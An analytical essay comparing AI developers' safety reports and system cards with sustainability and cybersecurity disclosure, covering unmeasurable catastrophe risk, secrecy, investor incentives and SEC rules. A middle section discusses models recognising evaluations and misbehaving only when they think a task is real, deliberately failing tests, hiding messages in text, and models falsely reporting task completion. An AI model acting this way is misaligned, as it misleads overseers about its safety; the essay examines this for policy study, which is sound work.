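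A developer could try to build a risk account in the same way, by multiplying the number of times people use a model by the chance that one use leads to a catastrophe. The developer knows the first number, but nobody knows the second, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. A test score can't provide that probability either. If a model's score on a virology exam rises from 60 to 80 percent, the chance that somebody uses it to make a weapon might double or barely change, depending on how many people want to make one, whether they have a laboratory and how well the model's safeguards work.

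In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic acknowledged that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company also warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure. Insurance premiums, which put a price on risk, may therefore not be available as a rough substitute for a unit.

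A developer's overall risk rating has no unit, so it is less reliable than a company's emissions total. The difference is smaller for other parts of these reports. Labour practices also have no natural unit, which is one reason ESG rating agencies disagree about them, and some results in a system card are easy to count, such as how often a model refuses a malicious request.

### What a few quiet years prove

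An emissions figure describes past emissions, and the evidence survives in fuel invoices and meter readings. A rating of "low" risk in an AI safety report is a forecast, and a wrong forecast about a rare disaster may go uncorrected for decades.

Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance that its models cause a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and a critic puts it at 1 in 20. An observer initially considers both estimates equally likely to be right, and updates after each year without a catastrophe.

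| Quiet years | Chance of this if the developer is right | Chance of this if the critic is right | Observer's confidence in the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 85.7% | 54% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 59.9% | 62% |
| 59 | 94.3% | 4.8% | 95% |

The observer learns almost nothing from three years without a catastrophe, because both the developer's and the critic's risk estimates made that outcome likely. Even though the critic's estimate is 50 times higher, it would take 59 years without a catastrophe to reach 95 percent confidence in the developer's estimate. A catastrophe in the first year would cut confidence in the developer's estimate to about 2 percent, but that warning would come too late to prevent the harm.

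The table also assumes the risk stays the same from year to year. Developers replace their models within months, so even a long period without incidents would mostly be evidence about models that nobody uses any more.

Near misses can provide feedback sooner than disasters. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment after incidents in which nobody died. But in 2024 Kolt and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. They want developers to report near misses as well. AI researchers would still have to guess how close an incident came to disaster, whereas aviation engineers have seen particular faults enough times to estimate how often each leads to a crash.

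Claims about AI catastrophe are less reliable than claims about emissions because feedback on them is poor, but everyday AI faults get faster feedback than emissions do. If a model falsely reports that it finished a task, thousands of customers may notice within days, whereas a sustainability report usually appears months after the year it covers. Companies' climate forecasts, such as how their strategy would fare under 2°C of warming, also can't be checked soon.

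### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a chimney, which gives off the same gas whether or not an inspector is watching, Volkswagen's diesel cars ran differently during official emissions tests. Their software recognised the test conditions and turned up the pollution controls, so cars that passed in the laboratory polluted far more on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise emissions tests, but a language model can learn to recognise a test without anybody intending it to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Its training data includes descriptions of how researchers test AI, and the tests often contain clues, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave. The written reasoning of recent models often includes a suspicion that they are being tested.

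Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tasks it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, it will misbehave in only 1 of every 10,000, and the developer's published rate will be ten times too low. The developer could correct the rate if it knew how many tests the model had recognised. But a model may suspect a test without writing this down, so counting its written suspicions gives only a minimum.

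Tests can also make a model's behaviour look worse than it is, since OpenAI found that some models behaved better in real use than in comparable tests. Tests of ability are less vulnerable than tests of behaviour, because a model can't solve a problem that is beyond it, though it could deliberately fail one that it can solve.

Developers can limit the problem by building tests from real work, as OpenAI did with its internal coding traffic, or by examining a model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a possible test. Anthropic treats this evaluation awareness as part of the broader claim that its models couldn't undermine its assessment of their alignment. Its discussion of that claim also covers whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, whether the model can hide messages in ordinary text, and exercises with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train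 to misbehave.

Outside testers don't solve the problem of a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. A second inspector with a separate instrument provides independent evidence about a chimney's emissions, but a model that recognises the developer's test may also recognise one from an outside evaluator such as METR. An honest developer and an honest evaluator could therefore agree on a wrong figure. Sustainability reporting has no close counterpart to this problem.

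### Secrecy with a good reason

Publishing an emissions figure rarely endangers anyone, but a full account of testing an AI model for biological weapons risks could, if it described which pathogens are easiest to obtain and how much the model could help someone produce one. An account of a developer's defences could also show an attacker which software to target.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers send different information to different readers. Only governments would receive descriptions of upcoming training runs and lists of training data. The results of dangerous-capability tests would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information themselves. Officials with expertise in biology or cybersecurity could see findings that the rest of the government did not.

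Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement has its own weaknesses. Somebody could intercept the information, and a government agency might not have the staff to understand or act on it. A developer might also send the agency an incomplete or inaccurate account, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

Developers can also cite security as a respectable excuse for leaving out an embarrassing result, so readers can't assume the worst when a report omits something. If two developers redact a virology result because it contains a usable method, and a third does so because its safeguards failed, the redactions look the same to readers. Companies that report on sustainability can cite trade secrets, but they can rarely claim that disclosure might lead to deaths.

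Secrecy is easier to justify for methods than for conclusions. A developer can usually disclose that a safeguard failed, and what it did next, without explaining how to defeat the safeguard. In some cases even the conclusion would help an attacker, for example by revealing that a monitoring system can't detect a certain kind of activity. Someone other than the developer should then confirm that secrecy is justified, as METR can do at Anthropic when it challenges a redaction.

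Secrecy makes the public version of an AI safety report less reliable than a sustainability report. The confidential version could be more complete than both, but only its recipients would know whether it was.

### A few companies and many reports

Thousands of companies publish an annual sustainability report, while a handful of frontier developers publish system cards every few weeks. Anthropic issued three in the ten weeks from 1 September 2026, for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the 5.2 models.

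There are so few AI developers that specialists can read nearly everything the companies publish and remember what each one promised last time, which makes individual reports more reliable. No single reader could do that for the 15,000 documents in Hajin Kim's study.

AI has so few developers that it is much harder to learn about the industry as a whole. Among the companies with emissions targets for 2020, 8.5 percent failed to meet them. If 12 AI developers broke a comparable promise at the same rate, the most likely result would be one failure, but there would be about a one-in-three chance of none. Researchers couldn't tell from such a small group whether AI developers were more or less trustworthy than other companies.

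Researchers would also struggle to tell whether a law had changed what developers do. Such studies need a comparison group, but California's law covers most of the leading American developers at once. If a researcher found a few developers outside the law to compare them with, a scandal at one company could change the result. Studying individual reports instead of companies would give a larger sample, but reports from the same company, such as ten OpenAI system cards, are not independent of each other.

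The fast pace of model releases also weakens scrutiny. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. By the time an outsider finds an error in a system card, many customers may have moved on to the next model. Developers also change their tests along with their models, which makes it harder to track a result over time.

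### Who acts on a system card?

Investors reacted to emissions figures in Britain and to danger orders at American mines, but they barely reacted to missed climate targets. Where they did react, managers had a financial reason to improve.

A system card has had no comparable audience, because until 2026 the best-known standalone developers were private. That is changing. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. Anthropic's prospectus contains more than 90 pages of risks. Such a list also protects the company, since investors who lose money will find it harder to claim they weren't warned.

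Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they began trading on 19 November at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors may have weighed the dangers and still found the shares cheap, so the jump doesn't prove that they ignored the dangers. But public shareholders have little formal power to demand more caution, because the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders who dislike what they read in a system card can still sell their shares.

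Investors also have no reason to price in the worst outcome. Mowshowitz jokes grimly in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's shares and bonds would perform identically if Anthropic killed everyone. In a smaller disaster, shareholders can lose only the value of their shares, even if other people die. A developer's share price may fall because of lawsuits and unhappy customers, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus, which mentions existential risk only briefly.

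Other readers can act on a system card. A bank may refuse to use a model that hides obstacles from its users, and a government may order further tests. But these readers don't put daily pressure on a chief executive that is as hard to ignore as a share price. For now, a developer has less to gain from an honest system card than a listed company has from a credible emissions figure. Anthropic's listing may narrow that gap for risks that could lose investors money.

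### Cybersecurity disclosure as a rival precedent

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) recommends a different precedent, the cybersecurity rule that the SEC adopted in 2023. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K, which companies use for urgent news, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Its annual report must also describe how it manages cybersecurity risks and who oversees them. The SEC developed the rule gradually, after issuing staff guidance in 2011 and a formal statement in 2018.

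Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to do the same for AI. The SEC would first explain which AI incidents are material, then add an item for them to Form 8-K and a standing section on AI to the annual report. An incident's effect on the business would trigger disclosure, for example when a model misprices loans or an outage interrupts a service. They prefer this test to thresholds based on what a model can do, because courts, investors and company boards already understand materiality.

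To show that companies need such a rule, they collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI from 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small language model to classify the 7,440 that had enough text. It labelled 66.6 percent positive, 18.4 percent negative and 15.1 percent neutral. The filings were mostly about commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and rarely mentioned safety.

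The cheerful tone of the companies' Form 8-K filings looks like the selective disclosure in sustainability reports, but the evidence is weaker. Companies use Form 8-K to announce deals, so the tone doesn't show that they withheld similar bad news. Most of the companies use AI rather than develop frontier models. Strauss and colleagues write that the cybersecurity rule "seems to have worked", but the only source they cite for this is the rule itself.

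Cybersecurity disclosure still has advantages as a precedent. A security breach, like an AI agent's escape from its sandbox, is a definite event with a date, so outsiders can check how long the company took to report it. Cybersecurity disclosure also has to deal with attackers who read the reports. Under the SEC's rule, a company can delay disclosure on national security grounds only if the US Attorney General decides that publication would be too dangerous. AI reporting could copy that arrangement for redactions.

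The main weakness of a disclosure rule written for investors is its test of what to report. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia about the breach of the Medicare portal. A four-day deadline might not have helped, because the four days start only when a company decides that an incident matters to its investors, and this one may not have. The larger the company, the more harm it can do to others before its shareholders feel it. A $100 million loss would be about 0.01 percent of Anthropic's value at its offer price. American courts don't judge materiality by size alone, but a rule for investors will still miss some incidents that matter a great deal to everybody else.

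The rule also wouldn't have covered OpenAI, which is still private. Strauss and colleagues foresaw this problem and blame the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that raised the number of shareholders at which a company must register from 500 to 2,000 and excluded many employees from the count. They would tighten those limits. The listings of Anthropic and SpaceX have made this change less urgent, but a developer can still avoid disclosure by putting off going public.

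Cybersecurity disclosure may be no safer politically than climate disclosure. On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind its climate rule, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, five financial trade associations had asked it to rescind or greatly narrow both parts of the cybersecurity rule. They argued that a separate requirement for cybersecurity gives that one risk too much weight, according to freewritings.law. The SEC is reviewing its non-financial disclosure rules almost line by line, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), and its chair, Paul Atkins, wants materiality to investors to be the only standard.

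That standard favours cybersecurity over climate, because a breach can cost a company money immediately. In January, lawyers still expected the SEC to keep scrutinising cybersecurity disclosures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026). But a new AI section in the annual report would face the same objection the trade associations raised.

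Cybersecurity is a better precedent than sustainability reporting for incident reports, but it is much less useful for system cards, in which developers make claims about harm that hasn't happened. Sustainability reporting is still the closer match for those claims, because there too a company asks readers to trust its broad account of its own conduct.

### Which differences matter most

The lack of a unit of measurement, the lack of feedback, and models' awareness of being evaluated all weaken the comparison. Researchers exposed misleading sustainability reports by checking them against independent facts, but there may be no such facts for a claim about catastrophic risk. A low rate of known errors in AI safety reports would therefore be much less reassuring than a low rate in emissions reports. These differences matter less for a developer's promises, because anybody can check whether a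 system card appeared on time or whether a model exceeded a published limit.

Reporting rules can allow for differences in secrecy, pace and audience, which mostly affect what a company may leave out, how often a report should appear and who should read it. The small number of AI developers is harder to allow for. Researchers eventually produced statistical proof that sustainability reports mislead, but with so few developers, governments that wait for the same kind of proof about AI safety reports may never get it.
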